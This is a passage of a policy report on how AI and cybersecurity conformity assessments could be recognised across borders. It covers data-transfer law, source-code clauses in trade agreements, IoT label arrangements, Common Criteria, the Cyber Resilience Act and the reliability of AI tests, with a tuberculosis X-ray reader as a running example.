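The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets personal data leave the European Economic Area by three main routes. The first is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard, so data can flow there without further formalities. Without one, the sender can sign standard clauses with the recipient, but must check that the law in the recipient's country does not stop the clauses from protecting the data. The third route is a set of narrow exceptions, such as each person's explicit consent. Four CPTPP members have adequacy decisions (Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), though Canada's covers only commercial organisations. No ASEAN country has one.

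Letting someone abroad view a file also counts as a transfer, so the GDPR still applies when an assessor in Singapore uses the remote access that the AI Act provides. Transfers within a corporate group count too. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States, and rejected the argument that Uber's European and American companies needed no transfer mechanism because they controlled the data jointly. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) cites the case as a reason companies are starting to keep data in separate regional systems. A fine of that size may also lead a hospital's lawyers to refuse a legal transfer.

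China requires operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle very large amounts of personal data to store personal data in the country, and it also controls data exports. An exporter of sensitive personal data, which includes health data, needs a government security assessment once it has sent abroad the data of 10,000 people since 1 January of that year. Below that number, it can use a standard contract or a certification scheme, whose detailed rules took effect in January 2026. Exporting data that the authorities class as "important" always requires the assessment. Chinese law also forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without permission. A Chinese AI developer might therefore be unable to lawfully send logs to a European authority investigating its system.

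Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has limited bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. For health data, "bulk" means data on more than 10,000 people, even with names removed. None of the six countries belongs to the three blocs, but the rule also covers foreign companies at least half owned by companies from those countries. An American hospital could hire a Chinese-owned laboratory in Singapore for tests using bulk health data only under security requirements that largely prevent the laboratory from accessing the raw data. The rule exempts de-identified data that a regulator needs to approve a medical device, but a private laboratory testing for another purpose might not qualify.

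ASEAN members' rules on sending personal data abroad differ widely. Singapore requires the sender to ensure that the recipient protects the data to a comparable standard, and a contract is usually enough. Vietnam's personal data law, in force since January 2026, requires the sender to file an assessment with the Ministry of Public Security within 60 days of the first transfer, and the ministry can order transfers to stop. A hospital in Hanoi could lawfully start sending scans to a Singapore laboratory for an AI test, then be ordered to stop before the test is finished.

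### How far trade agreements open the border

Trade agreements protect cross-border data transfers but leave most of these laws in place. The CPTPP, as quoted in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, requires members to allow transfers for business. Members can still restrict transfers for a legitimate public policy objective, if the restrictions go no further than the objective requires. The US-Mexico-Canada agreement has a similar rule on transfers. Its separate ban on requiring local servers has no public policy exception, according to the text in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*.

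The EU–Singapore digital trade agreement took effect on 1 February 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force*, 2026). It prohibits "unjustified" data localisation (European Commission, 2026), and most of the legal argument would be about what counts as unjustified. *Agreement on digital trade* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the treaty text, lists the forms of localisation it forbids, then allows exceptions for aims that include cybersecurity and "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence". A separate article lets each side keep whatever transfer rules it considers appropriate for personal data, as long as some general route for transfers exists. The GDPR therefore applies to a German scan bound for Singapore much as it did before.

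The agreement also excludes information that a government holds or processes, or that others process on its behalf. The CPTPP and the US-Mexico-Canada agreement have the same exclusion. Public hospitals hold many of the best test sets for medical AI, and this exclusion may put their scans outside the promises on data flows.

ASEAN's DEFA may turn out no stricter. In a note carried by Wired-Gov, techUK expected members to keep considerable room to set their own policies, and warned that several have traditionally been cautious about localisation. Willing members could still open data flows for medical testing first, under the option Cepeda reported.

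### Sensitive data in tests for bias

Tests for bias need especially sensitive data. To find out whether the X-ray reader misses more cases in one ethnic group, testers must know each patient's ethnicity, and the GDPR forbids processing that information without a special justification. The original AI Act gave one only to providers of high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July 2026 amendments extended it to bias detection and correction in AI models and systems more widely.

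The processing must be strictly necessary, and the company must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would do. It must also pseudonymise the data, control access, limit onward sharing and delete the data in good time. According to Orrick, the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias. It does not authorise exports either. A developer in Germany may now have a lawful reason to use ethnicity data, but the GDPR's transfer rules and the limits on sharing still restrict sending it to a laboratory in Singapore.

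Obstacles to shared testing affect small patient groups most. Suppose a German hospital has ten tuberculosis patients from one minority, and the AI reader flags eight. Its measured sensitivity for that group is 80%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. The hospital can't tell whether the reader meets the invented European threshold of 95%. If ten hospitals in several countries combined their results and the reader flagged 80 of 100 patients, the range would narrow to roughly 71% to 87%, and the reader would clearly fail. One hospital, or even one country, may never have enough patients to find this out.

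### Scans from Singapore, patients in Germany

Suppose the firm has tested the European version of its reader on 10,000 scans from Singapore, and a notified body in Munich wants to check the result. Singapore's law lets the hospital send the scans under a contract with suitable protections, so the transfer requires routine legal work but faces no serious barrier.

The legal obstacle is larger when data moves from Germany to Singapore. If a Singapore laboratory wants to test the reader on German patients' data, the German hospital can't rely on an adequacy decision. It would need standard contractual clauses, a review of Singapore's law and a valid reason under the GDPR for using health data in the test. Since 2024, German law has also allowed hospitals to process health data in the cloud only in Europe or in a country with an adequacy decision. So even with a contract that satisfied the GDPR,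 the laboratory might not be allowed to run the test on its own cloud servers.

Removing patients' names may help, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But the hospital can still identify its patients, and the ruling's effect on transfers abroad is not yet settled. Chest X-rays are also harder to anonymise than they look. Packhäuser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a neural network can recognise two X-rays as belonging to the same person.

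Even if all these legal problems disappeared and the Munich body confirmed every figure from Singapore, it still wouldn't know how the reader would perform in Germany, where tuberculosis is much rarer. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 patients had the disease. With 96% sensitivity and 83% specificity, the reader would raise 1,779 alarms, and about one in 19 would be correct. If only 10 of 10,000 German patients have tuberculosis, it would raise about 1,708 alarms, and only one in 178 would be correct. A radiologist who sees that many false alarms may soon start to ignore the reader's alarms.

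The notified body can calculate that effect in advance if it knows how common the disease is. A fall in sensitivity is harder to predict because it can come from different scanners, older patients or other lung diseases that look similar. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and found that, in three of five comparisons, they did significantly worse on images from outside hospitals. The networks had also learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, which helped them on images from the hospitals they were trained on because some had far more pneumonia patients than others.

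If the Singapore scans could move freely, the Munich body could verify the firm's work, but it would still need German scans to measure how the reader performs on German patients. Testing the reader in Germany on German scans would address both problems, because those scans would not have to leave the country.

### Testing without moving the data

In federated evaluation, the software runs where the data is held. The Singapore laboratory writes the test plan and sets the pass marks in advance. The firm packages its reader to run on the German hospital's computers, local radiologists supply the correct diagnoses, and the hospital sends back only the totals. MedPerf, an open platform from the industry consortium MLCommons, works this way, and researchers have used it to test brain-tumour software at 32 sites on six continents. The method also suits bias tests, because ten hospitals can combine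 their counts without sharing patient records.

When the hospital runs the test, the laboratory can't look at the scans that the software seems to have missed, so it can't tell whether the software failed or a radiologist entered the wrong diagnosis. It has to trust the hospital to select the patients fairly and run the right version. The firm also has to hand over a copy of its model. A company may do that for an X-ray reader but rarely will for a valuable general-purpose model. Developers normally keep such a model on their own servers, so the test questions have to be sent there. If those questions contain patients' records, the transfer problem comes back.

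Sharing only results is simpler. The German hospital runs its own test and publishes the sensitivity and specificity. These figures don't identify individual patients, but totals for very small groups can. If a town's hospital reports one missed case among two patients from a minority, neighbours may be able to guess who it was. A foreign regulator also has to take the result on trust, so the accreditation of whoever ran the test matters more.

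A secure facility lets the assessor examine the scans more closely, but only within a controlled computing environment, and the assessor can take away only statistics. The EU is building such environments under its European Health Data Space, which from March 2029 will let approved users test algorithms, including AI in medical devices, on health records from across the EU. The Singapore laboratory might have to send staff to Europe, since logging in from Singapore could count as a data transfer. Sending staff would cost far less than setting up a European subsidiary, but it would still cost enough to deter a small firm with one product.

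Synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records, can usually cross borders freely if nobody can trace it back to a patient. It is useful for checking that the AI reader accepts different image formats and can handle poorly exposed images, but it is weak evidence of diagnostic accuracy. A generator trained on Singapore scans will mostly produce scans that resemble those of Singapore patients, and it will leave out any unusual form of tuberculosis that was missing from its training data.

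For the X-ray reader, federated evaluation with a secure room for disputed cases looks best. The foreign laboratory would contribute its method and independence, and the hospital would provide data from patients similar to those whose X-rays the system will read.

### Source-code clauses

Governments began writing source-code clauses because software companies feared that countries would demand their code as a condition of market entry and pass it to local competitors. The clauses now also affect regulators who want to inspect AI.

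| Agreement | What it protects | When authorities may still see the code | Does it mention conformity assessment bodies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Code of mass-market software, except in critical infrastructure | No express right, though a government may require changes to the code | No |
| US-Mexico-Canada | Code, and algorithms expressed in it | For a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case | No |
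| EU–Singapore | Code | Before or after sale, to check compliance with laws that serve legitimate public aims | Yes |

EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, argues that such bans obstruct software oversight even with their exceptions. The German MEP Martin Schirdewan complains in *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025), a study he commissioned, that nobody had assessed how digital trade agreements might affect the AI Act. Defenders of the bans can reply that the exceptions already give regulators what they need.

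That reply is convincing for the EU–Singapore agreement. The agreement's exception covers conformity assessment bodies as well as regulators and applies before a product goes on sale, so it closely fits a notified body examining the X-ray reader. Schirdewan may be right that the EU should have studied the matter first, but the wording makes it hard to argue that the agreement forbids the audits in the AI Act.

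The exception in the US-Mexico-Canada agreement is narrower. A regulator could demand the code after the software had harmed a patient, because the demand would be part of a specific investigation. A law that made every developer hand over its code before sale would probably breach the clause. It is less clear whether the exception covers an examination of a single product before approval. The exception allows only a regulator or a court to have access, not a private assessor.

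Critics' case is strongest against the CPTPP's source-code rule. Its wording has not changed since IP-Watch (2015) published the draft of the original Trans-Pacific Partnership, when few regulators were thinking about AI audits. Mahusin and Prilliadi (2025), in *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, warn that a right to require changes without a right to see the code may weaken oversight. A regulator could still invoke the treaty's general exceptions, or argue that a demand for code during an investigation is not a condition of sale. It could also argue that specialised hospital software is not "mass-market", a term the clause leaves undefined. These arguments are reasonable, but a small regulator might prefer not to test them against a large foreign company. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, points out that members could also negotiate reservations to the rule.

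Even the EU–Singapore text leaves a gap that could hinder mutual recognition. It defines a conformity assessment body as one that acts for a party and checks compliance with *that party's* laws, so a lawyer could dispute whether the definition covers a Singapore laboratory that certifies products against European rules. A one-sentence clause in an agreement on AI assessors could remove the doubt.

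Source code matters less to AI testing than this debate suggests. A neural network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers learned in training, and reading the code around them reveals little about how many tuberculosis cases it will miss. An assessor learns more by running the model on good test data. The code matters when someone suspects a hidden function, such as the one that let Volkswagen's cars detect an emissions test. Mahusin and Prilliadi also distinguish access from disclosure, since an authority can read code on the developer's premises or through an escrow agent without publishing it.

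None of the three clauses mentions model weights. The US-Mexico-Canada agreement defines an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps", which doesn't describe a table of learned numbers well, so it is unclear whether the agreement covers weights. The agreement's current review may settle this, because ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible results. A side letter that protected weights without a clear exception for regulators would obstruct AI audits more than any of the present clauses. According to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations*, nearly every major industry group has asked the US government to preserve the existing digital trade chapter in full.

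It is unclear how DEFA will treat access to source code. Singapore's trade ministry said in May 2026 that the agreement addresses source-code protection (Abu Hassan, 2026, *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November*). JETRO (2025) had expected the agreement's provisions on source code and AI to be non-binding. In September, civil society groups were still asking ASEAN to release the text (Liang, 2026, *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact*). Mahusin and Prilliadi had urged the negotiators to allow access before and after sale, including for conformity assessments of high-risk systems. If the final text follows the CPTPP instead, ASEAN governments may restrict what their AI regulators can do before most of those regulators have been set up.

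### Adequacy and privacy certificates as precedents

Adequacy decisions show that a government can recognise foreign rules that differ from its own. The EU has used them to recognise the privacy laws of more than a dozen countries and territories. It makes these decisions unilaterally, based on whether the foreign system as a whole gives essentially equivalent protection. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two cases of mutual recognition of rules, but they studied agreements on products. *When AI Rules Diverge* suggests that governments examine the use of adequacy decisions for AI safety and cybersecurity.

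Japan's 2019 decision is the most useful model. Japanese law fell short of the EU's requirements on several points, so Japan wrote supplementary rules that apply only to data from Europe, without having to change the law for everyone else. Similarly, Singapore could keep its own AI rules and add extra ones for systems that its firms export to the EU.

The American decisions show how fragile this kind of recognition can be. The Commission accepted a framework called Safe Harbour in 2000, and the Court of Justice struck it down in 2015. Its successor, Privacy Shield, began in 2016 and had more than 5,000 companies relying on it when the court annulled it in 2020, with no grace period. The judges objected that American surveillance law went beyond what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy, problems that companies could not fix by keeping their own promises. The EU's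 General Court upheld a third framework in September 2025, and the claimant appealed.

Recognition of foreign AI rules could fail in the same way. Even if a partner country's laboratories do excellent work, a European court might find that its intelligence services can access the test data, or that patients there have no means of complaint. Recognition of assessors is less exposed to this risk because the product must still meet European rules, but the assessor may need European data to do its job.

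Under the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, by contrast, an approved body certifies that a company meets a common set of privacy requirements, and each country can require more under its own law. In this report's terms, the scheme combines a baseline with recognition of assessors. It grew out of an APEC scheme, and nine economies now run it, including the United States, Japan, Singapore and the Philippines. Singapore accepts the certificates as a basis for data transfers, and the US-Mexico-Canada agreement describes the APEC version as a "valid mechanism".

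Only a few dozen companies joined the APEC scheme in its first ten years. A certificate that doesn't replace national requirements saves a company little, and an AI baseline could have the same problem. Chin, Raho and colleagues (2026), in *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, still recommend expanding such data mechanisms, with additional protections, after comparing the United Kingdom, South Korea, China and Singapore. They see legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation.

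The EU and ASEAN have published a joint guide that compares the EU's standard clauses for data transfers with ASEAN's model clauses. The guide doesn't make the two sets interchangeable, so a company must still sign the European clauses to export European data.

Japan belongs to both systems. Its companies can normally send personal data to a foreign firm that holds a Cross-Border Privacy Rules certificate. When the EU recognised Japan's data protection law, it required an exception for data from Europe because it considered the certificate's protection too weak. If CPTPP countries agreed on their own AI safety certificate, the EU could likewise accept assessments from Japan but refuse any based only on that certificate.

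## Can products be recognised across different cybersecurity rules?

Since 1 January 2026, the UK has accepted security labels from Singapore and Japan as proof that a connected consumer device meets British law. A firm whose doorbell camera has a valid Singapore label can sell it in Britain without writing a separate British statement of compliance. All three countries belong to the CPTPP, but they arranged this through memoranda between their ministries and agencies.

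### Labels for connected devices

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act bars manufacturers from giving devices a shared default password. Manufacturers must also let buyers find out how to report a security flaw and how long the device will get security updates. The British rules and the Japanese and Singaporean labels all build on ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer devices, according to the UK Government's *Mutual recognition agreement with Japan and Singapore to simplify compliance* (2025). The standard has 13 groups of security provisions, and the British requirements come from the first three.

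A voluntary label can satisfy a compulsory rule because a device must still meet the label's requirements to get one. Most manufacturers in Singapore don't have to apply for the label, but a British inspector has no reason to care whether a manufacturer met the requirements by choice.

Britain is recognising foreign rules here, since the agencies in Singapore and Japan apply their own criteria. The decision was easy because every labelled device meets or exceeds the three British requirements. Britain did not have to weigh missed cases against false alarms, as a regulator would with the X-ray reader.

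The savings are modest because British law lets manufacturers declare compliance themselves. An exporter with a Singapore label avoids some paperwork but has no outside test to avoid. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025) also promises savings on duplicated testing. Those savings are more plausible for a manufacturer that wants a second label than for one that only wants to enter the British market.

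British products get less recognition in return. Singapore's label has four levels, and Level 1 covers the same three points as British law. Level 2 requires all the mandatory provisions of the ETSI standard. For Level 3, an approved laboratory also analyses the software, and for Level 4 it tries to break into the device. Compliance with British law is evidence for Level 1 only, so British products get a simplified application for that level but not for the others. The distance described earlier therefore depends on direction, since it is zero from Singapore to Britain but greater than zero from Britain to Singapore's Levels 2 to 4.

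Even the Level 1 route will soon be less useful for home routers. Singapore makes the label compulsory only for Wi-Fi routers, currently at Level 1. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, reports that Singapore will raise this to Level 2 for home routers by the end of 2027. British router makers will then need evidence that British law does not require.

Japan's lowest level, STAR-1, also goes further than British law. The *Memorandum Signed on Mutual Recognition of Labeling Scheme* (2025), from Japan's economy ministry (METI), treats the three British requirements as equivalent to three Japanese ones. British manufacturers therefore get faster access to the Japanese label, but do not receive it automatically. Japanese officials had already matched foreign rules to their own. A draft in the Product Compliance Institute's *Japan* (2024) lists, next to its rule on passwords, the matching clauses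 in the ETSI standard and in British, American and Singaporean documents.

The UK limited its risk by recognising fixed versions of the two schemes. The amending regulations, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2025), name version 1.4 of Singapore's scheme and the December 2024 edition of Japan's, and they require an unexpired label. If Singapore weakened its scheme, the new version would not automatically count in Britain. The drawback is that a stronger version would also not count until the government amended the regulations.

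Singapore has made similar arrangements with Finland, Germany, South Korea, the UK and Japan. The arrangement with Japan took effect on 1 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels*, and gives holders of one country's label a streamlined application for the other's. Its wording is soft, with the two sides stating that they "will endeavour" to strengthen their cooperation (METI, 2026).

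Finland became the first partner in 2021 but closed its scheme on 31 July 2025, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026). Compulsory EU cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment began the next day. A label arrangement can therefore lose its purpose when a partner's bloc replaces voluntary schemes with law.

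The UK has no comparable arrangement with the EU. Shepherd (2026) reports in *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* that the two sides plan to launch a digital partnership in 2027, which could cover cybersecurity and AI safety. Leaders have not yet settled the details, but their joint statement includes the phrase "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". That aim would still allow the two sides to recognise each other's assessors, but it makes recognition of each other's rules unlikely.

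### Common Criteria

Governments have a longer record of recognising security certificates for products such as firewalls, smartcards and operating systems. Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, is an international standard for evaluating these products. A licensed laboratory checks whether a product does what its manufacturer claims, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

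More than 30 countries accept such certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Some members, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Malaysia and Germany, also issue certificates, while others, including the UK, only accept them. Issuing members periodically check one another's work. China and Russia are not members of the arrangement.

The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. At level 1, the laboratory mainly tests the product's functions against the documentation. At level 4, it also studies the detailed design and source code, and at level 7 the developer must supply a formal mathematical description of the design. A product evaluated at a higher level has more evidence behind it but isn't necessarily more secure.

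Members recognised certificates up to level 4 until 2014, when they lowered the general ceiling to level 2. Evaluations at the higher levels depended heavily on each laboratory's judgement, so the results were hard to compare. The evaluations were also expensive, and some took so long that the manufacturer was selling a newer version before the old one was certified.

The members still recognise evaluations with requirements above level 2, up to level 4, but only if the laboratory follows a "collaborative protection profile". Governments, laboratories and manufacturers write this document together, and it sets out the requirements and tests for one type of product, such as disk encryption. The members therefore recognise detailed evaluations only where they have agreed in advance what the laboratory will do.

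European countries had gone further among themselves, recognising certificates up to level 4 in general, and up to level 7 for smartcards and a few similar products. In February 2025 an EU-wide scheme, the EUCC, began to replace their national schemes. It uses the same technical standard but has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend mainly on how capable an attacker the laboratory imitates. A certificate issued in one member state is recognised in all 27.

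A foreign government that wants its certificates to count under the EUCC must conclude an agreement with the EU and have an independent public authority that can supervise certifiers and penalise violations. EU countries still belong individually to the worldwide arrangement, so a Singaporean certificate can help in a European tender that accepts the arrangement's certificates. But it does not become an EU certificate, and this will matter more as EU law starts to require or reward EU certificates.

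### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets security requirements for nearly all hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages. The rules on notified bodies took effect in June 2026. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are using, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies.

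How much an agreement on foreign assessors would help depends on the type of product.

| Product | Example | Who assesses it | Value of recognising foreign assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Photo-editing program | The manufacturer | None |
| Important, class I | Password manager, smart door lock | The manufacturer if it fully applies suitable standards, otherwise usually a notified body | High until the standards exist, then low |
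| Important, class II | Firewall | A notified body, or a certifier under an EU scheme | Lasting |
| Critical | Smartcard | A certifier under an EU scheme if the Commission requires it, otherwise as for class II | Lasting, if the agreement also covers certificates |

Standards are late here too. The first CRA standard was published on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. This standard sets out general principles, and detailed standards for products such as door locks and browsers will follow. If those are not ready by December 2027, many class I manufacturers will have to find a notified body at about the same time.

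Article 34 of the CRA allows the EU to conclude MRAs, taking into account the partner country's level of technical development and its approach to conformity assessment. The AI Act's conditions mainly concern the individual assessor, while the CRA also requires the EU to consider the partner's whole system. A country that relies mostly on voluntary labels and self-declaration may therefore find it harder to qualify. Japan could be an early test case, because the European Commission says the EU and Japan have discussed possible links between the CRA and the Japanese label. Neither has announced an agreement.

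#### Where it meets the AI Act

A high-risk AI system that falls under both the AI Act and the CRA satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if it meets the CRA's requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that the AI Act demands. That level includes resistance to attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data or feeding the system inputs designed to fool it. An ordinary device test for weak passwords would not cover these attacks.

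The Tokyo company could use this shortcut if customers install its recruitment software on their own computers. If customers only use the software through a website, the CRA probably doesn't cover it, because the CRA covers cloud services only where they support a product. The CRA excludes medical devices, which have security requirements under their own law, so the Singapore firm would gain nothing for its X-ray reader from an EU–Singapore agreement on the CRA. Britain's recognition of the Singapore label would not help the firm either, because that recognition covers only consumer devices.

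For products under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the AI Act normally determines the assessment procedure, which for recruitment software is internal control. The CRA makes an exception for many important and critical products, whose cybersecurity must be assessed under its own procedures. Suppose a Canadian company sells AI software that manages a telecoms network and serves as a safety component of it. The AI Act would let the company assess the system itself. But network management software is in class I of the CRA, so without suitable standards a notified body would have to check its cybersecurity. An agreement to recognise cybersecurity assessors could help this company even though one to recognise AI assessors would not.

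### The EU–US promise of August 2025

In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU and the United States "will commit to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity". The statement doesn't specify a deadline, which products the agreement would cover or what type of recognition it would provide. The EU also confirms that American assessors can become notified bodies under the telecoms annex of the 1998 agreement, for all the requirements of its radio equipment law, including cybersecurity.

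The tariff promises in the same statement moved faster than the cybersecurity promise. The Council adopted two regulations to carry out the tariff promises in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026). In May, nine months after the cybersecurity promise, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) still described an "urgent need to start working". A month later it called on both sides to launch a work programme, which suggests that substantive negotiations had not begun.

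The two sides have also struggled to agree on how to hold talks. On 1 April 2026 the Commission announced that it was discussing a dialogue on digital technologies and markets with Washington (Agence Europe, *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation*). Later that month the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told Euronews (2026) that the US administration did not seem interested in a "formal structure" and preferred direct talks on specific issues. By June, the German newspaper Handelsblatt was describing a dialogue, led by the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen, about EU proceedings against American technology companies (*EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen* (2026)). Product testing could easily be overlooked in a dispute of that size.

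DIGITALEUROPE's *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026) proposes that officials start by choosing a few product categories and mapping each side's requirements, test methods and documents. They would then decide which test reports and certificates a manufacturer could use in both markets, and how to approve, supervise and remove assessors. The first trial would cover radio equipment under the 1998 agreement, where American assessors already have a legal route to recognition. Cloud services and other certification schemes could follow later. DIGITALEUROPE argues that even a failed trial would produce a useful record of where the two systems differ.

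The association represents companies that would save money, so its estimate of the benefits warrants some caution. But the design avoids several of the mistakes of 1998. It starts with a sector where recognition worked, involves laboratories and accreditation bodies from the start, and keeps product-testing talks separate from the wider political dispute.

However, the trial has little time because the cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment apply only until 11 December 2027, when the CRA replaces them. DIGITALEUROPE published its plan less than 18 months before that date, so negotiators who follow it would need to design the trial for the CRA from the start.

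The plan would also benefit American manufacturers more than European ones. The Cyber Trust Mark, the closest American counterpart for consumer devices, is a voluntary label, so the plan would spare American manufacturers a European assessment but wouldn't spare European manufacturers any compulsory American test. An imbalance in the other direction weakened support for the 1998 annex on electrical safety. Singapore and Britain got around a similar imbalance by offering unequal benefits, but Brussels might find that harder to defend to European manufacturers.

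### When governments refuse on security grounds

A government that distrusts a manufacturer can keep its product out of the market even if the product passes every technical test. Under WTO rules, national security is a legitimate aim of product regulation, and the CPTPP lets members take measures they consider necessary for their essential security interests. Even the Common Criteria arrangement lets a member decline to recognise a certificate when it wants to use the product to protect classified information.

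Under the CRA, EU member states can't add general cybersecurity requirements to compliant products, but they can restrict a product or supplier because of "non-technical factors", such as a foreign government's influence over the company. They can also set stricter requirements for equipment they buy for defence. A CRA assessment by a recognised foreign body would therefore remove the technical obstacle, but a member state could still restrict the product for political reasons. The EU is also revising the Cybersecurity Act, the law behind its certification schemes. Tar (2026) reported in *EU cybersecurity rules compromise expected in early June* that governments would still be negotiating the certification rules in the second half of 2026, so a foreign partner can't yet know which schemes it would be joining.

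The United States applies the same reasoning to assessors. In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which authorises radio equipment, voted to stop recognising laboratories that foreign adversaries own or control. It began withdrawing recognition from Chinese state-linked laboratories that September. It was concerned about their loyalty, which accreditation does little to establish. The Singapore laboratory in the earlier examples could lose recognition if a Chinese state company bought it, even with the same staff and equipment.

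China requires certain network equipment and security products, such as routers and firewalls, to pass certification or testing by institutions approved by the Chinese authorities. A Common Criteria certificate from Germany does not replace this approval process. The authorities can also review the national security risks of technology bought by operators of critical infrastructure. China has proposed a cybersecurity label for consumer devices, which Chia (2025) lists alongside Japan's. The label could in principle support an arrangement like Singapore's with Japan, but Western governments would probably limit such an arrangement to low-risk products, if they agreed to one at all.

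Cloud services raise a different problem, because the concern is often which government can order the provider to hand over data. American law can oblige companies under US jurisdiction to produce data that they store abroad. In response, France's SecNumCloud certification bars shareholders from outside the EU from holding more than 24% of a provider individually, or more than 39% together. Earlier drafts of an EU-wide cloud scheme contained similar conditions for the highest level, and governments argued about them for years. In November 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told diplomats to push back against foreign concerns about US access to data, according to EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law*.

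Passing laboratory tests does not help an American cloud company meet an ownership limit. If a French hospital requires a SecNumCloud provider and the X-ray reader runs only on an American cloud, the hospital will reject it however well it detects tuberculosis. The Singapore firm could move the software to a French provider, though this would be expensive. Changing providers would not help a company whose own nationality is the problem. Australia, for example, banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI products from federal government devices in February 2025, on the advice of its security agencies.

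An MRA can still work despite such refusals if it covers only technical evidence. The importing country would accept the foreign laboratory's measurements and make its security decision separately, publishing its criteria and reasons where possible. The agreement loses its value if governments use the security exception for ordinary products, because exporters would then pay for an assessment without knowing whether it will get them into the market.

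### From devices to AI systems that change

Regular updates cause little trouble for Britain's recognition of the Japanese and Singaporean labels. The three British requirements concern passwords, a contact for reporting flaws and a promised period of support, all of which normally stay the same when the manufacturer updates the software. Governments could recognise similar duties for AI quite early, such as keeping logs, naming a contact for incidents and telling authorities about changes to the model. A label for these duties would cover how the provider behaves, so a hospital could not use it to find out how many cases the current version misses.

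Common Criteria has had more difficulty with updates because each certificate covers one version of a product. If the manufacturer fixes a security flaw, customers may have to choose between the certified version with the flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. The arrangement lets the manufacturer keep its certificate after a minor change by documenting the effects, but a major change requires a new evaluation. The EUCC has added a procedure for approving a manufacturer's security patching process in advance.

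Retraining an AI system is harder to classify as minor or major than a repair to a password check, where the programmer can usually show which functions the new code affects. Retraining changes many of the numbers in a neural network at once, and comparing the old and new numbers won't show whether the X-ray reader now misses more cases on portable scanners. The assessor has to test it again, although the second test can be cheaper if the laboratory has kept a suitable set of images that the developer has never seen.

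Security and stability can also conflict. Suppose a researcher finds that a faint pattern on an image makes the reader overlook tuberculosis. The CRA's approach to ordinary products is to fix flaws without delay. But the firm may have to retrain the reader to fix this one, and retraining could change its accuracy enough to require a new assessment. If Singapore's authority approves the fix in a week and the European body takes four months, the firm must either leave European patients exposed to the flaw or maintain two versions. An agreement on AI would need a procedure for urgent fixes, with a temporary approval that both sides accept and a full test soon afterwards.

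The British method of naming a fixed version of a foreign scheme would suit only those AI requirements that change slowly. Test methods for AI may need revision every year, and few governments can amend their regulations that often. A joint committee could update the list of accepted tests instead, as long as each side could object before a new test took effect.

Collaborative protection profiles are probably the most useful model for assessing performance. Regulators from the EU, Singapore and Canada could write one for software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It would specify the range of patients and scanners, the attacks the software must withstand and the tests laboratories must repeat after retraining. Each government could still set its own pass marks. Writing a profile would take years for each type of product, and the approach would suit general-purpose models poorly because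 nobody can list all their uses in advance.

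## Are AI test results reliable enough to be accepted abroad?

If regulators in Singapore and Canada agreed on a protection profile for tuberculosis software, their laboratories would run the same tests. But before relying on a result from Singapore, the Canadian regulator would need to believe that the test measures what matters to patients, that another competent laboratory would get a similar result, and that the result still holds for the version on sale.

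Any of these beliefs can be wrong even if the others are right. Two laboratories could agree that the software detects 96% of cases in clean images from large hospitals, even though the clinics that buy it use portable scanners. Evaluators would call that test reproducible but not valid. Even a valid and reproducible result can become outdated, for example when the firm retrains the software.

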